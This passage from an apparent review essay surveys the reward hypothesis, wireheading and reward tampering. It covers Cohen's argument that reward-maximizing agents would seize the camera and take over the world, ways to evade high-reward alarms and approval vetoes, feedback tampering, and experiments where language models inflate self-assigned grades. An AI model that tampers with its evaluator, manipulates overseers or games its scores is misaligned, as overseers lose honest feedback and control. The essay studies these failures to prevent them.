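In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals the hypothesis holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories of observations and actions, and among lotteries over those histories. If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, the agent has a utility function over histories. A reward then exists in a weak sense, because we can define the reward for each step as the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history, whereas engineers normally use a Markov reward,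 which depends only on the latest step.

A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two possible continuations. The preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and can vary with the step. An earlier step can therefore weaken or cancel a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it.

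They proved that a Markov reward captures a goal exactly when the goal meets all five conditions. The utility of step t followed by history h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

If γ(t) is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards. A constant γ(t) below 1 is an ordinary discount factor, and a γ(t) of 0 means that nothing after step t matters.

The observations in these histories can be the agent's or its designer's. If they are the agent's, the reward has to be computable from the robot's own images and actions. If they are the designer's, an engineer who can see the tank can reward a hit that the camera misses. Both versions of the theorem start from preferences over observations, so neither determines whether a goal should be about hits or about images of hits.

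### Goals that a Markov reward can't express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions they produce. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where Bob's state is just his position.

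Their smaller example shows why. Suppose the robot shuttles between a left and a right station and fires either a short or a long pulse at each. The engineers want it to use different pulses at the two stations, but don't care which goes where. Let a be the total reward the robot collects on the left over the whole run if it always fires short pulses there, and b the total if it always fires long ones. Let c and d be the same totals for the right.

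| Pulse on the left | Pulse on the right | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | Yes | a + d |
| Long | Short | Yes | b + c |
| Short | Short | No | a + c |
| Long | Long | No | b + d |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

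This goal breaks Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, because whether a long pulse on the right is better than a short one depends on what the robot did on the left. The engineers can fix this by including the previous pulse in the state and rewarding every pulse that differs from the last. They could also use several reward numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward (2023)* proves that these together can pick out any set of such policies. One number could count short pulses and another long ones, and the engineers could require a minimum of each.

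Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 at a time. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

Even when a suitable reward exists, the obvious one may be slightly wrong. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a flag, with a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each move. Alice wanted it to be extremely cautious near a fire along the way. The obvious reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, led to a slightly different policy from the one she wanted. A reward designed by an algorithm led to a policy she accepted.

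Their other kind of counterexample is weaker. Alice might prefer one policy to another because of what Bob would do under it in a state he can never reach. No reward can favor the policy she prefers, but Bowling and colleagues answer that the two policies produce identical histories, so neither achieves the goal better. This is fair as long as Bob stays in his current environment. If Alice might move him to one where he can reach that state, she has a reason to care about the difference.

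Limits on averages cause problems too. Suppose the robot should get as many hits as it can while using at most one unit of energy on average. Plan X gets three hits for two units, plan Y gets one hit for one unit, and plan Z does nothing. The robot has to choose Y because X uses too much energy. Now suppose a coin toss replaces the chosen plan with Z half the time. X then averages 1.5 hits for one unit, which is within the limit, and Y averages 0.5 hits, so the robot should choose X. Adding the same chance of Z to both options has reversed the robot's preference, which violates the condition that Allais's lottery players also violate.

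In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas. They accept the theorem but question whether every goal must meet its conditions. The first condition requires that an agent can compare any two options, but some philosophers think that happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, have no common measure. Other conditions rule out some attitudes to risk that seem reasonable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep reward as one of several languages for describing goals.

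Their criticism applies to utility functions as much as to rewards, since four of the five conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's and only the fifth is specific to Markov rewards. It also doesn't support pinyaka's position. If a designer can't put a goal into a single number, an evaluator that returns a single number can't fully judge that goal, and an agent that wanted only the evaluator's output would want something simpler than what its designer wanted.

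### Three jobs for one number

The reward hypothesis treats reward as a way to state a goal. In a working system, reward can have at least three roles. It can be the quantity a planner tries to maximize, the signal used to train a policy, or evidence about what is valuable.

Reward has the first job in AIXI, but many practical planners work differently. *Reward Function Design* points out that planners in a common family of systems score plans with a learned value function, an estimate of future reward, and don't consult the real reward function. Training pushes the estimate toward the real rewards, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations. If the blue-shooting robot had never tampered with its evaluator during training, its learned value function might give a low score to a plan that would bring endless reward.

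The second job needs no planner. Suppose the robot has a single adjustable weight, θ, and when the camera shows something blue it fires with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 it fires half the time. In a policy-gradient method, training code nudges the weight after each action so that rewarded actions become more likely:

θ_new = θ + α · r · (d/dθ) ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and α sets the size of the update. For firing, the derivative is 1 − p. Suppose the robot fires, hits, and receives a reward of 1. With α = 1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of firing rises from 0.50 to 0.62. A second rewarded shot raises the probability to 0.71. If the robot holds fire, the reward is 0 and the weight does not change.

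Training has only strengthened the robot's link from blue to firing. Only the training code uses the reward, and nothing in the policy represents it. If the engineers delete that code and unplug the evaluator, the robot will still fire at 71% of the blue things it sees. Like Alexander's original robot, it doesn't want reward or hits.

Yet training does tend to increase reward, because each update, averaged over the robot's possible choices, is α times the slope of expected reward. The question "What does the agent optimize?" does not distinguish the learning algorithm from the trained policy, so one participant in the later debate suggested asking separately what each optimizes.

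The outcome is less clear if the robot has a second input, which is active when the robot predicts that firing will bring a reward. This input has its own weight, which starts at 0, and the sum of the active inputs' weights determines the probability of firing. If both inputs are active when the robot first fires and gets its reward, the update raises both weights to 0.5. Training therefore strengthens the response to expected reward as well as the response to blue. If someone later jams the evaluator so that it always returns true, the robot will fire at empty air with probability 0.62.

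### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of systems trained this way. Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods without a built-in planner and accepted that AIXI maximizes reward.

The argument is partly about definitions. Dewey claimed that reinforcement learning can only define reward maximizers, and Turner thinks claims of this kind confuse what the training process does with the trained system's goals. The robot with one weight supports Turner. Dewey's claim is true if "reinforcement-learning agent" means an agent that maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. It is false if the phrase means any agent that reinforcement learning has produced, which is what people who worry about trained systems usually mean.

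Turner also argued that reward isn't a kind of utility function, because it reinforces the computations that led to it and doesn't rank outcomes. This is too strong as a general rule, since a chess program's reward of 1 for a win does reflect what its designers prefer. But designers also give rewards to help an agent learn faster, which Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs". A reward halfway through a maze doesn't mean anyone wants the agent to be there. The update rule treats both kinds of reward the same way, so we can't infer a designer's goal from the rewards without knowing why the designer chose them.

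The most disputed part was Turner's prediction that trained agents won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it cares about putting trash in the can, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less trash would end up in the can.

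This argument resembles Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's explanations of why agents protect their goals, and it has the same gap. It shows that a robot that already cares about trash would avoid the button, but not that training will produce such a robot. One commenter pointed out that in early training, reward and a finished task nearly always occur together. The agent might come to want the task finished, the reward or some of each, and the commenter thought it was hard to predict which. Other readers who liked the argument wanted to weaken "won't" to "won't necessarily".

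Turner proposed calling a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For the blue-shooting robot, that means overwriting the verdict instead of shooting the tank behind it. This test depends only on choices, so a system could pass it without containing any explicit representation of reward.

Some critics replied that the argument covers too few systems. One said it leaves out the agents people care about, humans and language models, which can model the world and will optimize reward if they are smart and knowledgeable enough. Another reader asked for theorems or papers to support that claim. An agent that can predict its reward could pursue it, as the critic says, but being able to predict something isn't a reason to want it. Language models are hard to place in this debate because developers often train them with policy-gradient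 methods, but they can also make plans. Another researcher compared the question to asking whether a learning algorithm converges, since both answers depend on the details of the system.

In 2022 Turner assumed that an agent in early training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. By 2025 Turner had revised this assumption, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning starts. It therefore resembles the robot with two inputs more than the robot with one. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely, partly because that text may also include claims that clever AIs always seek reward, and models may act accordingly. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one.

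Turner also separates reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. A system that hardcodes the answers to its tests is gaming the specification, whether or not the score is its goal. Mentioning "higher reward" in its written reasoning doesn't show that the score is its goal, since the phrase could loosely mean doing well.

### Target states and success metrics

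De Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that agents don't typically learn to pursue reward as such, but thinks reward does more than reinforce. He distinguishes target states, which are the states of the world an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which is a quantity it uses to represent how valuable a state is. Eating ice cream could be a target state, and the value that a biological reward signal conveys could be the success metric. Agents usually acquire target states by optimizing for a success metric.

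On this view, reward can be a success metric without being a target state. Terminal and instrumental goals are both target states, and they differ in their place in a plan. Someone may read a textbook in order to prove a conjecture, and want to prove the conjecture for its own sake, whatever process first made them care about it. So even if an agent acquired all its goals by optimizing a success metric, it wouldn't follow that the metric is its terminal goal and the rest are means.

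De Font-Reaulx gives two reasons to think agents need such a metric. An agent that keeps learning has to weigh pursuing its present targets against exploring for better ones, which seems to require a common scale. Many neuroscientists also think animal brains compare different goods on a single scale of value.

The first reason doesn't hold for every learner. After its first reward, the robot with one weight still holds fire 38% of the time, so it keeps trying the alternative without comparing values. The second reason is better evidence about animals, but the scale an animal uses to compare goods needn't be something it wants more of, just as a shopper can compare goods in dollars without wanting to keep the dollars.

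### Reward as value and reward as evidence

If reward is a success metric, it could either be what makes a state valuable or only indicate that it is. On the first reading, reward constitutes value. De Font-Reaulx illustrates the standard theory with temporal-difference learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect from each state. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it calculates an error,

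δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and adds δ to V(s). A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with a reward of 1. If it expected nothing, the error is 1, and from then on the sound predicts value. The reward corrects the estimate, and it is also the thing the mouse is estimating. An artificially produced reward of 1 is therefore worth exactly as much as the cheese.

On the evidential reading, which de Font-Reaulx prefers, reward only helps the agent estimate a hidden value. Suppose the blue-shooting robot fires into smoke and thinks it has a 50% chance of having hit. Its evaluator returns true after 97% of hits and, say, 5% of misses. If it returns true, the robot should raise its estimate to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.05), or about 95%. But if the robot had first overwritten the evaluator to always return true, it would get that result whether it hit or missed, so its estimate should stay at 50%. Overwriting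 the evaluator is therefore pointless, because the robot learns nothing from the result.

An agent can learn in this way without explicitly calculating probabilities. De Font-Reaulx notes that the ordinary temporal-difference rule still reaches the right values in simple settings if the signal is correct on average. Random errors cancel out over time, unlike those of an evaluator that always outputs "true".

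### Which job would make the verdict a terminal goal

Suppose again that the evaluator's verdict is the reward. The verdict is a terminal goal if the robot's planner predicts the rewards it will receive and values them for their own sake. This is the purest form of the first job, and it is what pinyaka described. A planner that judges plans by its present reward function, or by a value function it learned in training, also maximizes a number, but that number isn't the evaluator's future verdict.

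When the reward only updates a policy, the evaluator's verdict is one cause of what the robot does. The verdict could still become a goal if training strengthens plans that aim at reward, as the second input suggests, but that would depend on what the particular robot learned. Two robots with the same evaluator and training code could learn different goals because they started with different ideas or tried different actions first. Whether training tends to favor robots that pursue reward is a separate question.

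When the reward is evidence, the robot wants accurate verdicts as a means to something else. De Font-Reaulx says that nothing has terminal or instrumental value outright, because every motivation tracks the same hidden quantity. In practice, though, a robot that used verdicts as evidence would treat its evaluator differently from one that wanted the verdicts themselves. If the evaluator got stuck on "true", the first robot would have a reason to get it repaired, while the second would have a reason to keep the engineers away.

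## When the evaluator has to be learned from a person or a signal

Engineers can build a robot that judges plans with its present evaluator only if they can write the evaluator down. They can roughly do this for hits on blue things, but nobody can do it for whether a nurse cares well for a patient or whether a customer is satisfied. In those cases the agent has to defer to a person, or to a signal a person sends, and it can influence both. This is Demski's hard problem of wireheading. The designer wants an agent that tries to satisfy someone but has no reason to manipulate them into being easy to satisfy.

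The problem includes what Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering, in which an agent interferes with how people train or update its reward function. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out that it can write its own, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward.

Demski points out that the hard problem can arise even if the utility function is inside the agent. Suppose designers define an agent's utility as whatever an imagined human society would choose after deliberating under ideal conditions. The agent can't simulate this society, so it has to estimate what the society would choose. It infers that the society would probably simulate the real world to understand what it was deciding about, and that the simulation would contain an exact copy of the agent, which would make the same decisions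 the agent does. If the copy could escape from the simulation and take over the deliberations, the agent could make its own values easier to satisfy just by being the kind of agent that would do this.

Demski suggests that such an agent should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function and consider only their effects on the real world. This resembles the reinforcement-learning agent that ignores future changes to its reward function. But Demski knows of no general solution to the hard problem that is as clean as building the evaluator into the planner.

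### Two explanations of the same rewards

*Environmental goals* describes an agent that receives a signal of 1 when there is an apricot on a plate and 0 when there isn't. As long as the signal is always right, learning to get the signal and learning to put an apricot on the plate are the same thing. But a capable enough agent can find a way to get the signal without putting an apricot on the plate.

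In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this idea into an argument about very capable agents. Cohen explains it in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that shows how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is magic so that the example can set aside the problem of measuring goodness. The agent starts without a model of the world and must learn how its actions affect its reward.

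Cohen compares two models that the agent might form. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. By Bayes' rule,

P(distal | data) / P(proximal | data) = [P(distal) / P(proximal)] · [P(data | distal) / P(data | proximal)]

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward equally well. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same even after a million rewards.

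The agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. An agent that maximizes reward then has a reason to control what the camera sees. If it plans far ahead, it also has a reason to stop anyone from taking that control away, and Cohen thinks the best way to do that would be to take over the world.

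Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent thinks the proximal model is and how far ahead it plans. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and controlling the camera's view would earn 1 if the proximal model is right. Preparing the test takes ten steps that earn nothing, so the agent gives up 6. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, the test raises its expected reward by 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, on each later step. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the agent cares about more than 1,500 later steps. If the probability is one in a billion, it has to care about more than 15 billion.

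One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a physical way to tell it, such as a button. A revised proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, would fit the new data perfectly. But this model is a little more complicated than the original, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether such additions could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

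The paper test refutes the claim that the reward always equals the number on the box, but not the claim that the number is what matters and the reward is usually an accurate reading of it. If you breathe on a thermometer and the reading rises, you don't conclude that you have warmed the room. Similarly, an agent that can treat its reward as a faulty reading might conclude that it has only blocked the camera. The argument therefore applies to agents whose goal is whatever turns out to produce the reward.

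### The six assumptions

The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely each is to fail for at least a certain share of very advanced agents, if their developers aren't trying to make it fail. Cohen describes the estimates as deliberately optimistic.

| Assumption | Where it might fail | Chance of failure | Minimum share of agents |
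|---|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | An agent with one narrow task | 10% | 5% |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that assumes the worst | 40% | 40% |
| It has no large initial bias toward the distal model | A program that has only ever played chess | 25% | 35% |
| It can test the two models cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards | 30% | 30% |
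| If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator | 15% | 10% |
| It can beat a weaker agent at any game it is possible to win | An agent no more capable than people | 5% | 1% |

Whether the third assumption holds depends heavily on the task. For a chess program, the model "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the winner. A robot that works among people already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

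Critics who deny that trained agents pursue reward have disputed the first assumption, or at least what Cohen takes it to imply. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out what raises the score in each game and do it. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it elsewhere. One commenter replied with the example of a monk who believes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change the monk's goals. The video game example shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue a score, but not that it will treat its own reward as a score in every other setting.

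Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It keeps its most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the policy with the best worst case under those models. Suppose it gives the proximal model 80% and the distal model 20%. Controlling the camera's view is worth 1 on the proximal model and 0.1 on the distal one, while honest work is worth 0.6 on both. An agent that averages over the models values control at 0.82, so it chooses control. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps both models and chooses honest work, because its worst case is 0.6 and the worst case for control is 0.1.

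This protection disappears if the agent drops the distal model, which could happen if β is too low or the wind blows a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Pessimism also discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. But the ideal version takes too much computation to run in general.

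### Feedback that can't penalize its own pursuit

Demski makes a similar argument about training. Feedback can discourage behavior that lowers the feedback, but it can't discourage a policy from aiming at the feedback, because a policy based on an accurate model of what produces the feedback will always score at least as well as an equally capable policy based on any other model. For example, engineers can punish a robot for tampering with its circuits, but this training doesn't rule out the robot manipulating the engineers.

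Turner replies that the timing of rewards may matter more than what they are given for. An agent might come to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learns how its training works, it may already be earning nearly all the available reward, so further training would change little.

The robot with two inputs, one for blue things and one for expected reward, shows how this could work. Suppose training has already raised the weight for blue to 3 before the robot can predict rewards, so it fires at 95% of the blue things it sees. Once it can predict rewards, its next rewarded shot at a blue thing adds only about 0.05 to the weight for expected reward, compared with 0.5 when both weights started at 0. The increase stays this small only while blue things and rewards occur together. If the robot then expects a reward, fires at something that isn't blue and gets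 the reward, the weight for expected reward rises by almost 0.5.

Demski tentatively doubts that the order of training examples matters this much in large neural networks. One theory of how they learn suggests that an example changes a network in nearly the same way whenever it appears in training. Turner thinks this argument would wrongly rule out cases where order matters. For example, an AI that valued diamonds could learn about its training and set its learning rate to zero before the next update. Demski accepts that order may matter more in reinforcement learning than in language models.

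### Value learners

Dewey proposed that an agent could be uncertain about its utility function and learn about it from experience. Such a value learner picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(u | h) · u(h)

where h is a possible history of actions and observations, and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function given that history.

*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to you at home or at work. The drone assigns equal probability to each place and can check where you are before it delivers. Say a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. If the drone used its present mixture of utility functions, delivering to either place would be worth 0.5 and checking first would lower that to 0.4. A value learner checks because it uses the utility function it will have afterwards, which makes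 checking worth 0.9.

The rule P(u | h) is part of the design, so the drone can't change it by overwriting its own memory. But the inner sum depends only on the history, which makes a value learner an observation-utility agent with a complicated utility function. Its uncertainty protects against manipulation only if the rule does. If people supply the updates, the agent may be able to gain by influencing those people. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests asking whether the agent would benefit from pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains.

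*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* mentions an algorithm that is supposed to ask users for a secret password. It earns reward when a user enters the right password, so it has an incentive to tell users the password. The paper calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent can't manipulate it at all, in which case learning works much like ordinary Bayesian updating. A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the agent can't change what it will learn on average. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its engineers want it to shoot bottles. If it can settle the question by tossing a coin instead of asking them, the average stays the same, but the robot learns nothing about what they want.

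One remedy is for the agent to predict future updates with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The agent would then knowingly plan with a false model, but it would gain nothing from pressing the button.

### Reward as evidence about a hidden utility function

Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses rewards to learn which utility function is the right one. By itself, this doesn't prevent wireheading. In one of their examples, a chess agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing has a utility of −1 and a one-third chance that it has a utility of 1. A neutral position has a utility of 0 either way, so the agent should prefer it to losing, which has an expected utility of −1/3. Instead, the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. It treats this reward as real evidence and concludes that losing has a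 utility of 1.

They prove that such an agent values every action exactly as a reward maximizer would. The update rules out every utility function that disagrees with the reward, so the agent's final estimate of utility always equals the reward.

They solve this by letting the agent take an action only if its prediction of the reward it will observe agrees with the prediction implied by its beliefs about the utility function. If it loses with a rigged sensor, it is certain to observe a 1, but the probability of a 1 under its beliefs about utility is only 1/3, so it can't take this action. If it loses with an honest sensor, both probabilities are 1/3, so it can take this one.

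Under this rule, the agent can't expect an action to change its beliefs about the utility function on average, but it can still learn from what happens. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't make you think there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the fridge.

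In a simulation with 20 states, the reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the new rule limited the other agent to states where the sensor was accurate.

Everitt and Hutter proved their result only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The result also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor works correctly, which designers have to arrange, for example by starting with a few states where they know it does. The rule removes the incentive to rig the sensor but still allows some accidents. In the neutral position, for example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because the agent expects a 0 anyway.

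### When a perfect score is suspicious

Everitt and Hutter also sketch an agent that models how its sensor might alter the reward, and uses this model to infer what reward the principal actually issued.

Suppose an engineer scores each of the blue-shooting robot's sessions from 0 to 10, and the robot has spent a session shooting green bottles. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer approves of this. An engineer who approves gives a 10 only 4% of the time, and one who disapproves never does. The robot also thinks there is a 1% chance that something has rigged the score channel to always report 10. The table shows what the robot should believe after one perfect score, and after a second perfect score for another such session.

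| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a 10 | After one 10 | After two 10s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest channel, engineer approves | 49.5% | 4% | 66% | 7% |
| Honest channel, engineer disapproves | 49.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rigged channel, engineer approves | 0.5% | 100% | 17% | 46% |
| Rigged channel, engineer disapproves | 0.5% | 100% | 17% | 46% |

The first score of 10 raises the robot's confidence that the engineer approves from 50% to 83%, and the probability that the channel is rigged from 1% to 34%. The second 10 raises the probability that the channel is rigged to 93%, so the robot's confidence that the engineer approves falls to 54%. An agent that took scores at face value would have been certain of the engineer's approval after the first 10.

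This calculation works because the designers gave the robot a good description of the scores a rigged channel would produce. If they had expected a rigged channel to produce ordinary scores, the robot would have taken two 10s as strong evidence of approval. Everitt and Hutter fear that specifying how a sensor might alter rewards will be too hard in most settings, especially if the designers can't interpret the agent's internal representation of the world.

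An alarm for high rewards is simpler but easier to evade. Cohen imagines designers who never give a reward above 0.9, so an agent that predicts a reward of 1 must be planning to tamper. If they then train the agent not to set off the alarm, it can still give itself the highest reward that won't trigger the alarm.

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues added unreliable rewards to the standard framework of reinforcement learning. In a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward, but the agent may observe a different one. The researchers proved that without further assumptions, no agent can do well in all such processes.

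For example, suppose an agent observes a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room B. The signal may be accurate, or it may be reversed, so that the true rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent's observations are the same in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards in the two cases add up to 1. It therefore averages no more than 0.5 in at least one case, although it could have averaged 1 by staying in the right room. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the observations don't distinguish the two cases.

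Designers can escape this result by giving the agent information that doesn't pass through the same channel. With decoupled feedback, people judge situations that the agent isn't in. For example, an engineer at a desk could say how good it would be to tint the robot's lens, and the lens couldn't affect the answer. But people have to understand the situations they judge. Cohen imagines someone rating a long series of complicated actions followed by normal-looking observations. If some of the actions secretly launched a program that seized power, the rater might not notice.

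### Learning from people's choices

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that machines should be uncertain about their true objective, because this would make them more deferential to people. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning formalizes this idea as a game in which a person and a machine share a payoff. Only the person knows what the payoff depends on, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

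Suppose the blue-shooting robot sees a blue van. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its engineers want it to shoot the van, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that they don't, in which case shooting would be worth −20. Shooting has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Asking an engineer who always gives the right answer is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. So the robot asks, even though nobody has told it to obey. If the engineer gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking is still worth 3.2.

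But the robot defers only while it is uncertain. If it becomes 99% sure that the engineers want it to shoot the van, shooting is worth 9.7 and asking the unreliable engineer is worth about 7.9, so it will shoot without asking, even if it is wrong about what they want. Demski thinks the approach could work if researchers solved the problem of specifying goals about the environment, and if people were perfectly rational or the machine could correct for their irrationality.

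Even sensible choices can mislead an agent about what a person values. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables. The paper proves that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can treat means as ends. In the purest case, people compare single steps and prefer those with better prospects. The method then learns each state's prospects and treats these prospects as how good the state is in itself.

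Their main example shows how much harm a small mistake of this kind can do. In a version adapted to the robot, with illustrative numbers, the robot waits an average of 100 steps for a target, aims for one step for a reward of −1, and hits the target in one more step for a reward of 20. It then waits for the next target. This cycle earns 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step. The robot can also keep aiming indefinitely.

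The engineers prefer clips in which the robot is aiming, because aiming leads to hits. Suppose the robot therefore learns a reward of 1 for aiming instead of −1. Aiming forever then earns 1 per step under the learned reward, while shooting at targets earns 21/102, or about 0.21, so the robot never fires. It gets −1 per step by the engineers' real standard, the worst possible result, even though it learned the correct values for waiting and hitting. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where the best states are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

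### Approval in advance and rewards the agent would have seen

An approval-directed agent takes the action that a person would rate most highly in advance. Demski describes this as an attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one by using the person as the evaluator. The action can't change a rating that comes before it, but the person has to foresee what the action will do. Cohen adds that such an agent would be about as capable as one that imitates a person who carefully considers every option.

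Approval offers less protection if it is only a veto over an agent that still pursues reward. That agent would look for actions that seem harmless to the person checking them. Cohen argues that the veto adds almost no safety against a very advanced agent, because any plan to gain power would already have to avoid looking suspicious.

In direct learning, from Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, the agent treats feedback as evidence about the reward function people intend and maximizes that function directly. Corrupting the feedback would only deprive the agent of information. But the designers have to specify how feedback, including corrupted feedback, depends on people's intentions. Everitt and Hutter thought this kind of model would be hard to write.

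The same research led to agents that learn from counterfactual rewards. Cohen describes a version from Everitt's 2018 thesis in which the designers choose a fixed policy they know is safe, and the agent estimates the rewards it would have received by following that policy. The agent then judges all its plans by what those rewards would have taught it. Tampering with the real reward channel doesn't help, because the safe policy wouldn't have tampered with it. The method fails if the designers are wrong about the safe policy or if the agent estimates the missing rewards badly. It also limits how much the agent can learn about its goal once it starts doing useful work.

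In the magic box example, the safe policy would never put paper in front of the camera, so this agent would never find out whether the distal or the proximal model was right. Cohen expects it to serve both models. It would put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, and devote vast resources to guarding the paper and vast resources to making the world better.

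## Experiments on whether trained language models pursue the verdict

Cohen's agent can't tell from its past rewards whether they depend on the magic box or on the camera's view of it. Similarly, when a language model does what its developers want and gets high scores for it, researchers can't tell whether it is pursuing the developers' goal or the scores. Recent experiments separate the two by letting models award their own scores, or by changing what models believe about their evaluators.

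### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* includes a proof about when manipulating a measurement beats doing the task. The agent's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on its observations, while the reward its designers intend depends on the true state of the world. A task-focused action can affect the observations only by changing the world. Africa and Ting make three assumptions:

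- One action manipulates the observations so that its expected reward is always 1.
- Every task-focused action has an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.
- The agent can take the manipulating action in every state.

With discount factor γ, an agent that manipulates at every step gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that takes one task-focused action and then does as well as possible gets at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r_task, so manipulation earns more reward whatever the value of γ.

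The result depends on manipulation being perfectly reliable. Suppose honest work earns 0.95 per step, and engineers catch one manipulation in ten and give it a reward of 0. Manipulation then earns 0.9 on average, so honest work earns more. The lemma also describes the best policy for maximizing reward, which training may not find.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to see what training does find. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. For summaries, "accuracy" meant how closely the wording matched a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and, like the training of the robot with one weight, used a policy-gradient method.

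There were three conditions. In the control condition, an external score for the answer was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was the reward.

On summarization, the reward Llama gave itself rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an external score set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't.

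The models saw the same self-grading prompt in both of those conditions, so the extra 0.37 comes from the link between grade and reward. The 0.55 is harder to interpret because a good summary can share few words with the reference, so a model that grades it highly isn't necessarily overconfident.

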